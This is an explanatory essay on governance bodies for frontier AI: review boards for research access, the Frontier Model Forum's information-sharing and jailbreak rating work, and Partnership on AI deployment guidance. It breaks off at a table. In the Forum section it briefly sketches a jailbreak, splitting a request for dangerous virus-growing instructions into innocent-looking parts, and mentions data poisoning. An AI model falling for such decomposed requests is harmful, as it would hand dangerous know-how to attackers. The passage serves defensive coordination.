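# Norm-setting bodies for frontier AI: what they are for, what they may decide and how they last

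## What such a body does and what its standards cover

A norm-setting body for frontier AI is a standing organisation, outside any single developer, that publishes and revises shared rules for how companies test their most capable AI models and whom they allow to use or study them. In early 2023, Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that discussions of safe release had no standards body and no default convener. A year later, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that a fairly small number of for-profit companies, most of them Western, made release decisions by weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. Researchers, company heads and legislators have since proposed changes to that arrangement, which differ mainly in how much of the decision they would take away from the developer.

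### Models, norms, standards and laws

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is an early example. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time, but there is no agreement on where to draw that line. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Our mission*, by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI developers, defines it as a model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 proposal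 by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, would let a new standards body choose the benchmarks and update them regularly.

Before training starts, a company can estimate how much computing power it will use, so it knows early whether SB 53 will apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer that found a way to train with less of it could reach the frontier while staying under the threshold, and a model above the threshold remains "frontier" in law long after better ones have overtaken it. Under the Forum's definition, the same model stops counting as frontier once a stronger rival has been in wide use for a year. California's legislators seem to have foreseen this problem, because the act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year. Bateman and colleagues called the frontier "a fuzzy and contentious line", and any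 body that sets rules for frontier models must first decide which models those are.

Norms, standards, laws and mandates are easily confused. Take the rule "test for biological misuse before release", meaning that before outsiders can use a model, its developer finds out whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon. As a norm, this is a shared expectation. Developers follow it because their peers would think badly of one that did not, and nobody has settled how much testing is enough. It becomes a standard once somebody writes down which models to test, which tests to use, who runs them, how long before release, and what counts as a failure, all precisely enough to check. Hassabis's proposal supplies some of these details. An outside body would assess models for biological threats, among other dangers, up to 30 days before release.

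A law is backed by the state's power to compel, but it can be vaguer than a standard. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. But the developer writes its own protocol for these assessments and chooses its own thresholds, and the disclosure rules don't require a model to achieve any particular result. Unlike a voluntary standard, the act carries a penalty for ignoring it, though a modest one. Changes to the bill cut the maximum civil fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators acted because they found that, although the major developers had already made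 safety frameworks an industry custom, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

A body's mandate is what it may do, over whom, and by whose authority. Two bodies could run the same biological test under very different mandates. The body Hassabis proposes would at first test only the models that companies chose to submit. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

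### What counts as release

People use "release" for quite different acts. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a May 2022 Stanford proposal by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, uses it only for making a model, or the data and code behind it, available to outside researchers. It does not cover products for the public. SB 53 comes close to the reverse. Its duty to publish arises when a developer "deploys" a model, which does not include giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A body could therefore have thorough standards for release in one sense and none in the other.

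Liang and colleagues break the decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how.

Liang and colleagues divide what a developer can release into direct and indirect assets. Direct assets let outsiders use a model that already exists. The most limited form is developer-mediated access, in which the developer runs an experiment on the researcher's behalf. Access through an API is broader and lets outsiders send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Releasing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, gives the most access. Indirect assets help outsiders understand how a developer built a model, or build one themselves. They include papers, training code, training data and computing resources. The line between the two groups can blur, because a sufficiently detailed paper could in principle let a rich and determined group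 rebuild the model. Publishing the paper would then be much the same as releasing the model. Liang and colleagues add that, in practice, papers leave too much out.

The possible recipients form three rings. The inner ring is colleagues whom the developer knows and trusts, the middle ring is people who apply through a public call and win approval, and the outer ring is the general public. Each step outwards gives the developer more diverse critics but less assurance about what they will do.

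Liang and colleagues favour staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and takes each one only when certain conditions are met, such as enough time for analysis and a pass on a safety test. Solaiman recounts that OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Staged release depends on the developer keeping control of the weights in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

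How to release a model is mostly a question of upkeep. Liang and colleagues compare a released model to software that its maker should keep supporting. Researchers should be able to report failures publicly, as programmers report bugs, and the developer should warn users when it changes or retires a model. A study of a model's biases is hard to repeat if the developer has replaced the model without notice.

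Three common kinds of release come out very differently on these questions:

| | Paper only | API access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | An indirect asset: an account of the model | A direct asset: use of the model on the developer's servers | A direct asset: a copy of the model to run and alter |
| To whom | Any reader | The public, or approved users only | Anyone with the hardware to run it |
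| When | On publication | In stages if the developer wishes, with the option of withdrawal | Once, with no way back |
| How | Corrections to the text | The developer can monitor use and update the model for everyone | The developer can issue new versions but cannot recall old copies |
| Example from 2022 or before | DeepMind's Gopher | OpenAI's GPT-3 | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

API access is a form of structured access, in which the developer controls the channel and can close it. A developer can also give structured access to weights by hosting them on its own machines and letting researchers work on them there. Solaiman arranges the options in six levels from fully closed to fully open, one of which is staged release. The four questions are more useful for writing a standard, because staging is a schedule that a developer can apply to any kind of access. GPT-2, for example, was released in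 stages until the full model was available to download.

### The case for deciding together

Every answer to the four questions has to balance the benefits of open study against the risk of unsafe use. People can adapt a foundation model to so many ends that no single organisation will foresee all its dangers, so outsiders with different training and backgrounds need to examine it. They find more when they have more access. With an API they can probe a model's answers, and with the weights they can also develop new ways of fine-tuning it. But the same access helps anyone who wants to remove the safeguards. Bateman and colleagues concluded that releasing weights tends to magnify a model's potential for both good and harm, and that the harm can be irreversible.

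How much this matters depends on what the models can do. In July 2024 Bateman and colleagues tentatively concluded that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld. Models have since become much more capable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited his company's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models now endanger cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

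Liang and colleagues argue that developers should stop deciding separately because one unsafe release can harm everyone, however careful the others have been. Suppose nine developers hold back models that could help with a biological weapon and a tenth posts the weights of an equally capable one. The restraint of the nine then does very little to protect the public. Caution also delays a company's products and reduces its sales, while most of the safety it produces goes to other people, so each company has reason to spend less on it than all of them together would want. Economists call this a collective action problem. Hassabis, who runs one of the competitors, writes of an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress is outrunning understanding. Deciding separately is also wasteful when developers do not share their findings, because each pays to discover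 harms that others have already found.

These problems need different solutions. Developers can end the waste just by sharing what they learn. A company that would like to be more careful but fears falling behind needs some assurance that its rivals face the same tests. Neither sharing nor assurance would stop a developer that intends to go ahead regardless, so some proposals include a power to block or punish.

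Letting developers differ also has advantages. Bateman and colleagues thought a wide range of open, closed and mixed strategies acceptable for the models of 2024. When one company publishes weights, another sells API access and a third publishes only a paper, observers can compare what researchers learned and what misuse followed. A common standard adopted too early would end that comparison, and any mistake in it would affect every developer. This is a good argument where the harms are small and visible. It is much weaker for open weights at the frontier, where nobody can undo a release that goes badly, and Bateman and colleagues admitted that it was still unclear how to assess the overall effects of either open or closed models. Developers can also share a procedure without adopting a single policy. Liang and colleagues wanted developers to agree on how to decide what to release, though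 they did not expect them all to reach the same decisions.

### What a body may do

A body can have any of seven functions, which run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Convening. It brings rival developers, academics and civil society groups together to talk.
2. Writing guidance. It publishes advice, such as how to test for biological misuse, which developers are free to ignore.
3. Sharing information. Developers tell one another, and perhaps governments, about threats and failures they would otherwise keep to themselves.
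4. Recommending access. It reads a researcher's proposal and advises the developer whether to grant it.
5. Testing. It examines models itself, so developers have to hand them over.
6. Certifying auditors. It decides whose tests and audits count.
7. Punishing breaches. It fines or expels a developer, or blocks a release.

The order is only rough, because a body can hold a power near the bottom of the list without the ones above it. For example, it could certify auditors without ever testing a model. The power to test a model is also separate from the power to block its deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator cannot stop a deployment, with Anthropic's, in which the government can.

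There are four positions on what the body should be, and each would give it different functions from this list. The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed would bring developers and outsiders together and recommend access, but the developer would make the final decision. Voluntary groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI, which also has academic and civil society members, bring organisations together, write guidance and share information. Supporters of an industry-funded authority want it to have functions further down the list, like FINRA, the private body that polices US brokerage firms under a federal agency. Hassabis's version would test models and eventually keep those that failed off the US market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an authority without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier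 AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing, incident reporting and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined in September 2026. Amodei would give the government the strongest powers, following the example of the US aviation regulator. A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks.

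## The case for a review board that decides research access case by case

In May 2022, computer scientists Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani and philosophers Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich proposed a foundation models review board. It would consider outside researchers' requests to study a model one at a time and advise the developer on each, a much smaller role than that of a government agency that can block a release. The board would start without a rulebook, and they expected the rules to develop from its decisions.

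### From request to release

The process has five steps:

1. The developer posts a call for proposals, which lists the models on offer and the research it considers most urgent. Microsoft had already issued a similar call for its Turing Academic Program.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages. It explains the aim of the study, the type of access and amount of computing it needs, the harm it might do and how the researcher would limit that harm. Early results from a smaller model help.
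3. The board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three members, one of whom represents the developer. They judge its scientific merit, its importance and its ethics plan. They can also question the researcher and negotiate over the type of access.
4. The chairs summarise the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal.
5. The developer makes the final decision. If it approves, it gives the researcher the access agreed.

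Liang and colleagues thought the board would work only if everyone had a strong reason to take part. Researchers would get a single place to apply for access, advice on how to do the work responsibly, and a better understanding of the problems developers face in practice. Developers would get feedback on their release plans and an orderly way to ask outsiders for help, and would no longer be solely responsible for setting the standards. The public would benefit from wider scrutiny of the models. These gains are uneven, because a researcher may have no other way to study a closed model, whereas a developer can already invite whichever outsiders it likes.

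The board would have to meet three requirements. Its members should be knowledgeable about what the models can do and how they affect society. They should be representative of universities, companies and civil society, and of different institutions and demographic groups. The board should also be legitimate, which limits the number of seats that developers can hold. Liang and colleagues thought that a board dominated by developers would neither win nor deserve public trust, but that one without any developers might get little done and lose touch with reality. They asked for a "pragmatic balance" but did not say how many seats each group should have.

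They also wanted the board to work in the open unless it had a compelling reason for confidentiality. It would decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and names, but the design required that the wider community know if a developer went against the board's recommendation.

### How decisions become norms

The board would decide whether one researcher should get one kind of access to one model, for a particular purpose and at a particular time. Liang and colleagues argued that people can weigh benefits and risks much more easily in a specific case than in the abstract. Reviewers who disagree about whether developers should share model weights may well agree on whether a particular laboratory should have them for a particular experiment. Norms would then emerge from a series of such decisions.

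Case law develops in much the same way. A court settles the dispute before it and gives reasons, and later courts apply those reasons to similar disputes or explain why a new dispute is different. After enough cases, lawyers can state a rule that no legislature wrote. But a lower court must follow a higher one, while nothing would oblige the board to follow its own past decisions.

Suppose a privacy researcher wants to find out how many real phone numbers and home addresses a language model has memorised from its training data. She can query the model through an API, but if it doesn't produce a number, she can't tell whether it never learned the number or a filter removed it. With the weights, she could run the model without the filter and calculate how likely it is to produce each digit of a known number. She could also retrain it slightly to see whether suppressed records come back. In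 her proposal, she asks to download the weights, attaches results from a small open model, and promises to search only for 500 volunteers' details and publish only totals.

The chairs send the proposal to a security engineer at the developer, a professor of privacy law and a member of a digital rights group. The engineer objects that a downloaded copy could leak, and that whoever obtained it could extract the details of people who never volunteered. The professor asks whether an API that returned probabilities would be enough. The researcher replies that it would be enough for the first half of the study but not for the retraining. The member of the rights group wants the results published, but only after the developer has had time to fix what the researcher finds. They settle on six months' access to the weights on the developer's machines, with no copying, and 90 days' notice to the developer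 before publication. The chairs recommend approval on those terms, the developer agrees, and the board publishes the decision with its reasons.

That decision sets a precedent much more specific than "support privacy research". Someone studying memorised personal data can work with the weights on the developer's machines if API access is not enough to answer the question, the people she searches for have agreed, and the developer gets 90 days' notice. When a second researcher asks another company for the same thing, the reviewers can start from those terms, and the company will find it awkward to refuse what its rival granted. A third researcher then asks to retrain a model to test how much information about dangerous pathogens it can produce. This study also needs the weights, but the people at risk are the general public, and volunteers cannot consent on their behalf. The reviewers might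 recommend that the developer's staff do the retraining and show the researcher only the scores. That would limit when researchers can work with the weights themselves, and after a dozen more cases somebody could write the norm down as a standard.

The first decision helps later reviewers mainly because the board published its reasons. If the board had announced only the approval, reviewers would know that somebody once got access to weights, but not which facts had justified that access.

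### The Stanford and NeurIPS reviews

Liang and colleagues pointed to two recent precedents for this kind of review, one at Stanford University and the other at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 to fill a gap in research oversight. American universities have institutional review boards to protect the people who take part in studies, but federal rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Much AI research therefore escapes ethical review. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) described how the university's AI institute withheld grant money until a project had completed the new review. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. The institute first picked the proposals it wanted to fund, and then a panel of academics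 from fields including medicine, philosophy and computer science reviewed them, with at least two panellists reading each one.

In its first year the panel handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones for further work, and eventually supported all 41. Panellists raised a risk the researchers had missed on 26 of the 35 small proposals. One team planned to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. After two rounds of comments, the team promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project, so that others in the field might copy them.

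Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects and heard from 23. All were willing to go through the ethics review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. The second figure is imprecise because so few people answered, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied for the grant because it came with an ethics review. Interviews with 16 researchers produced firmer evidence but a smaller effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, including one who rebuilt the project around privacy, and six more were at too early a stage to say.

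The NeurIPS review comes at the end of a project, when researchers submit a finished paper. Any of the paper's ordinary reviewers can flag it for ethics reviewers to examine. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year, the first at full scale. The organisers wanted to educate authors more than to police them. They made acceptance conditional on ethical improvements for eight papers, all of which eventually got in. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds. Liang was one of the conference's programme chairs that year, so he knew the difficulties at first hand.

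Later evidence suggests that a review has more effect when it comes early and the reviewers control something the researcher still needs. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, another large AI conference, and that were published or submitted elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn. In 83% of cases the authors left the criticised methods and procedures as they were, changing nothing relevant in 217 papers and mostly just the wording in another 153. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The study may understate the effect of the flags because it cannot count authors who abandoned a project.

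As at Stanford, the review board would see a study before the work began, while the researcher still needed access to the model. But a researcher who has downloaded the weights has little reason to keep an inconvenient promise, much like an ICLR author after the decision. This is another reason to prefer access on the developer's machines, where the developer can end the study if the researcher breaks the terms.

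### Objections and replies

The developer makes the final decision. Liang and colleagues answered that a developer's refusal to follow the board's advice would be public, and that the discussion would sometimes bring out facts that changed the developer's mind. Stanford's funder also kept the final decision, but the panel supported every proposal in the first year, so nobody learned what would happen if the two disagreed. The two cases also differ in leverage, which matters more. At Stanford, the researchers had to change their behaviour, and they needed the money. With the review board, the researcher needs the model, but the developer needs nothing that the board can withhold. The board could therefore make researchers more careful, but it would have much less power to make a developer grant access. A developer that disliked the idea could decline to post a call for proposals, and then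 there would be no recommendation for it to reject in public.

Defenders of the board can reply that reputation matters to developers as well. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'* presents Reich's argument that professional norms, backed by peers' disapproval, can deter people where the law is weak. The article acknowledges that such norms can fail. They did not stop He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who produced gene-edited babies and afterwards lost his job and was sentenced to prison. Disapproval probably works best on companies that want to hire researchers and be on good terms with universities, and has less effect on a company that has decided to live with the criticism.

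Such a board would also need a steady supply of qualified reviewers, who are hard to find. The NeurIPS pilot in 2020 had a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021). For 2022 the organisers invited 328 people and 128 agreed (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, 2022). Demand can also grow quickly. Nishi and colleagues found that the number of flagged submissions at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

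Liang and colleagues hoped to limit the work by keeping proposals short and having researchers link related ones so that reviewers could coordinate. If the board received 300 proposals a year and each had two reviewers from outside the developer, it would need 600 outside reviews. In 2021, each NeurIPS ethics reviewer handled four or five papers on average. At that rate, the board would need roughly 120 to 150 reviewers, which seems manageable. When NeurIPS re-invited everyone from the year before and issued an open call in 2023, 396 ethics reviewers came forward. But an open call wouldn't solve the harder problem of finding people who understand the most capable models and don't depend on the companies that make them.

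A more serious worry is that the cases may never add up to a rule. If the outcome depends on who happens to review a proposal, past decisions are a poor guide to the next one. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this at NeurIPS in 2021. Two independent committees reviewed the same 10% of submissions and reached different decisions on 23% of those papers. Because the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions, roughly half of the accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had run the process again.

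Ethical judgments were even less consistent. Bengio and colleagues reported that among 882 papers that went to two committees, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the committees shared some basis for their judgments, but they usually disagreed about which papers to flag. Even ethics reviewers who read the same flagged paper disagreed in about a quarter of cases about whether it had an ethical problem at all.

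A board also does not build up precedent just by deciding cases. Institutional review boards in American medicine have handled research proposals for decades, yet *Managing What You Can't Measure* (Rosenfeld 2020) found that they had little access to their own earlier decisions and no way to learn from the reasoning of other boards. The rules require them to record their reasons only for contested decisions, and the minutes often contain only what the rules require. So a new member cannot easily find out how the board handled a similar study two years earlier.

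These are partly problems of record-keeping, and a new board could avoid them from the start. Rosenfeld proposed labelling each study by features such as its level of risk, so that members could find comparable cases and see the reasoning. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, a paper on health records research, recommends that boards compile summaries of their past decisions to guide members and researchers. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which deals with the use of medical records in England and Wales, adopted that approach. In interviews, Stanford's researchers also asked for a list of problems from past projects and anonymised examples of good statements.

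By November 2024, the Stanford review had covered more than 160 proposals and 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. Staff code every proposal and every panellist's comments by subject, risk and remedy. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These counts help applicants prepare by showing what panels worry about, but to serve as precedent, the record would also have to show which remedies the panels accepted and why.

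Individual cases have led to general guidance at least twice. In 2021 some NeurIPS submissions used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Reviewers missed these papers, and the organisers found them only with a late keyword search. The next year's guidelines listed such datasets for authors and reviewers to check. At Stanford, a team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. The panel thought the team's safeguards were too weak. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. The panel's organisers then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

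The dataset list was easy to write because anyone can look up whether a dataset has been withdrawn. The same NeurIPS reviewers also argued about whether researchers may train models on data downloaded from public repositories and how copyright applies. Luccioni and colleagues reported that the guidelines were too general to settle such questions. Similarly, a review board could probably soon agree on norms for notice periods or hosted access to weights, where reviewers mostly need to learn what works. It would probably take much longer to agree on questions such as how much biological risk a study may run, where reviewers disagree about what matters.

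The last objection is that Liang and colleagues excluded commercial deployment, so the board would hear only requests from researchers. But one of their main reasons for wanting shared norms was that a single developer could cause great harm by releasing an unsafe model. A company that sold access to such a model, or posted its weights for everyone, would never have to come before the board. Their answer was to start small and stay concrete. That has some merit, because developers and outsiders have the most interests in common on research access, and what researchers discover can inform later decisions about public access. Still, the board would do much more to reduce wasted and duplicated effort than to prevent a reckless release.

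### What became of the proposal

Nobody appears to have set up the board. In March 2024, almost two years after the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) listed it among related proposals without indicating that anyone had acted on it. Liang and Bommasani were among the co-authors.

By then they were working on other ways to make the companies more transparent. They had helped to create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. They turned to the regulation of models with public weights in *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues). In June 2023 Stanford HAI (2023), an institute at their university, urged US officials to invest in public evaluations of foundation models and to monitor the supply chain behind them.

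The review board would have helped researchers who needed more access than the public had. But by 2024 many researchers were testing products that anyone could use, and they feared that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them for it. In a 2024 paper on safe harbours, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith and not to penalise the accounts of people who did it. Researchers would have to follow rules on matters such as privacy and reporting flaws to the company. Whether the legal promise applies depends on how the researcher behaved, which a court can judge afterwards, so nobody has to approve the study in advance. This avoids much of the reviewing that a board would need, but it doesn't help researchers who need a model's weights.

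The second promise retained independent review. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities, public bodies or non-profits decide which researchers to exempt from the usual restrictions. Each organisation would vouch for its own people and take responsibility for any misuse, which the developer could trace through the organisation's API keys. This would spread the work over many institutions, whereas the 2022 plan relied on one board. Some of the benefit of precedent would be lost unless the institutions published their decisions and read one another's. A developer could also still pick only a few partners and leave out its critics.

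A few months later, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) surveyed the access that six companies offered and found that the developers still controlled who got it. Its last recommendation was an access programme run by an independent intermediary, which is close to what the review board would have been. It addressed this recommendation to policymakers and the other seven to the industry.

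## The case for voluntary guidance from companies and partnerships

The review board would have judged one researcher's request at a time. Other people think a shared body is most useful when it collects what developers know about safety, writes down the best of it and persuades everyone to use it, without judging anyone. They argue that most of the people who have tested the strongest models, and watched safeguards fail, work for the companies that built them. These people will probably speak more freely to an organisation that cannot fine their employer. Guidance is also quick to write and correct, because nobody has to pass a law first.

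Two organisations already work this way. Only companies that develop or deploy frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum. The Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, also admits universities, charities and news organisations.

### A forum for the companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 it still had only these six members, so xAI and every Chinese developer were outside it. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for business leagues such as chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum does not. Its members' fees pay for it, and it is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

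To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a track record on safety, and intend to contribute to the Forum's work. According to a 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, this meant that an applicant had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a deployment. It also had to support outside evaluations and promise at least three years of funding. These conditions were fairly demanding, but the page mentioned no checks after admission and no grounds for expelling a member.

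The executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to an operating board with one representative from each company. In 2025 at least four of the six representatives worked in policy or public affairs. The founders also wanted outside advice, and in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, an early statement of their plans, they promised to set up within months an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. The Forum's website still promised an advisory board in 2024, but by September 2026 it no longer mentioned the board.

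The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

### How rivals share information

The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what information the companies could share and arranging legal protection, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may discuss. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, as the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged briefings about work that members were publishing, including several jailbreaks (techniques for making a model do something its safeguards should prevent) that Anthropic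 had found.

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or training data that somebody has deliberately corrupted.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who might be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

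Suppose a safety team at one company discovers that its model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if the user splits the question into a dozen innocent-looking parts. The team first confirms that the discovery fits one of the categories, in this case a vulnerability. The company can then send the details to the other members through the Forum's secure channel, although it does not have to. The other members try the same trick on their own models.

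Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information shared with them only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These include testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and producing training data that closes a known gap. All nine concern safety or security, so a recipient could not use the information to make its product sell better. If several members report similar problems, the Forum can turn the lessons into guidance for all members.

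The Forum wants to keep this channel separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority that something has gone wrong. Many useful warnings never become incidents. A near miss may fall below the threshold for a legal report but still help other developers see where to look. If sharing it could trigger a duty to report or a penalty, companies would share less. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* makes a similar point about safety research, that a company's lawyers and press officers may let it show rivals a finding they would never let it publish.

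It is harder to establish what the members have shared. In February 2026 the Forum reported, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. But it gave no counts and did not name any decision that a company had changed. In May it wrote of "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, again without an example.

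Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. The Forum could still publish the number of reports, or the usual time between a report and a fix, without revealing how any attack works. Outsiders currently have to take the Forum's word that the channel is useful.

The founders wanted governments and others to take part in the channel, but in its first year only Forum members could use it. The Forum's next step was to try it with other frontier developers.

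### Technical reports and research grants

Much of the Forum's published work is about frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' policies for managing severe risks. To write one, a company identifies the main risks and sets capability thresholds beyond which a model could enable serious harm. It then tests whether each model has reached those thresholds and adds safeguards if it has. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the Forum published five technical reports on how to do this. They cover capability tests, thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page also lists 18 shorter briefs up to the end of July 2026.

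Some briefs address questions that any standard would have to settle. One from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those developers should make public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Another, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further tests or stronger safeguards.

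In November 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is in cybersecurity. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* argued that without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and repair minor problems before serious ones. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compared the Forum's version to CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings using the scale, and is taking comments until 21 December.

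The Forum's main contribution to research is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that its four founding companies and several philanthropists created in late 2023. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute ran it at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

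The grants have produced tests that any developer's safety team can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with photographs and microscope images to measure how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights, another recipient, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Tests like these help because companies need to measure a threshold in the same way for it to be of much use.

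### From GPT-2 to the Partnership's guidance

The Partnership on AI became involved in release decisions after a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released smaller versions first and withheld the full model until November. Some researchers welcomed the caution. Others thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and complained that they could not check its claims without running the model themselves.

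The delay was also hard for one company to maintain alone. In August two recent graduates of Brown University trained and released their own version of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. When OpenAI did so, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Nobody can tell which, because OpenAI did not release a comparable model all at once.

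There was no agreed procedure that OpenAI could follow or that its critics could hold it to. In early 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership, of which it was a member, brought researchers together to discuss when to publish risky work. In 2021 the Partnership issued recommendations for individual researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. It wanted them to consider harmful uses early in a project, before the paper was finished.

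After its work on papers, the Partnership addressed models in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first published in October 2023. A developer answers three questions on a website, and the answers determine which practices the developer sees.

First it chooses a type of model. "Specialized" models do one narrow task and are hard to misuse. "Advanced" models include chatbots and image generators, as well as some narrow models in sensitive fields such as biology. "Frontier" models go well beyond the current state of the art. Next it chooses one of four types of release: open access, which includes the weights; restricted access through an API or hosted service; closed development, with access only for staff and a few outside testers; or a research release, meant to demonstrate an idea. Last, it says whether the release is a major update to an existing model.

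Take a small company that wants to publish the weights of a model that composes piano music. Music generation is the Partnership's own example of a specialised model. If the model could also imitate living singers, the company would have to treat it as advanced, because voice impersonation is in that category and developers in doubt should choose the more capable type. Publishing the weights makes this an open-access release, and it is not an update. The company would then see a list of minimum practices, along with recommendations for going further:

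| Stage | Minimum practices include | Recommendations include |
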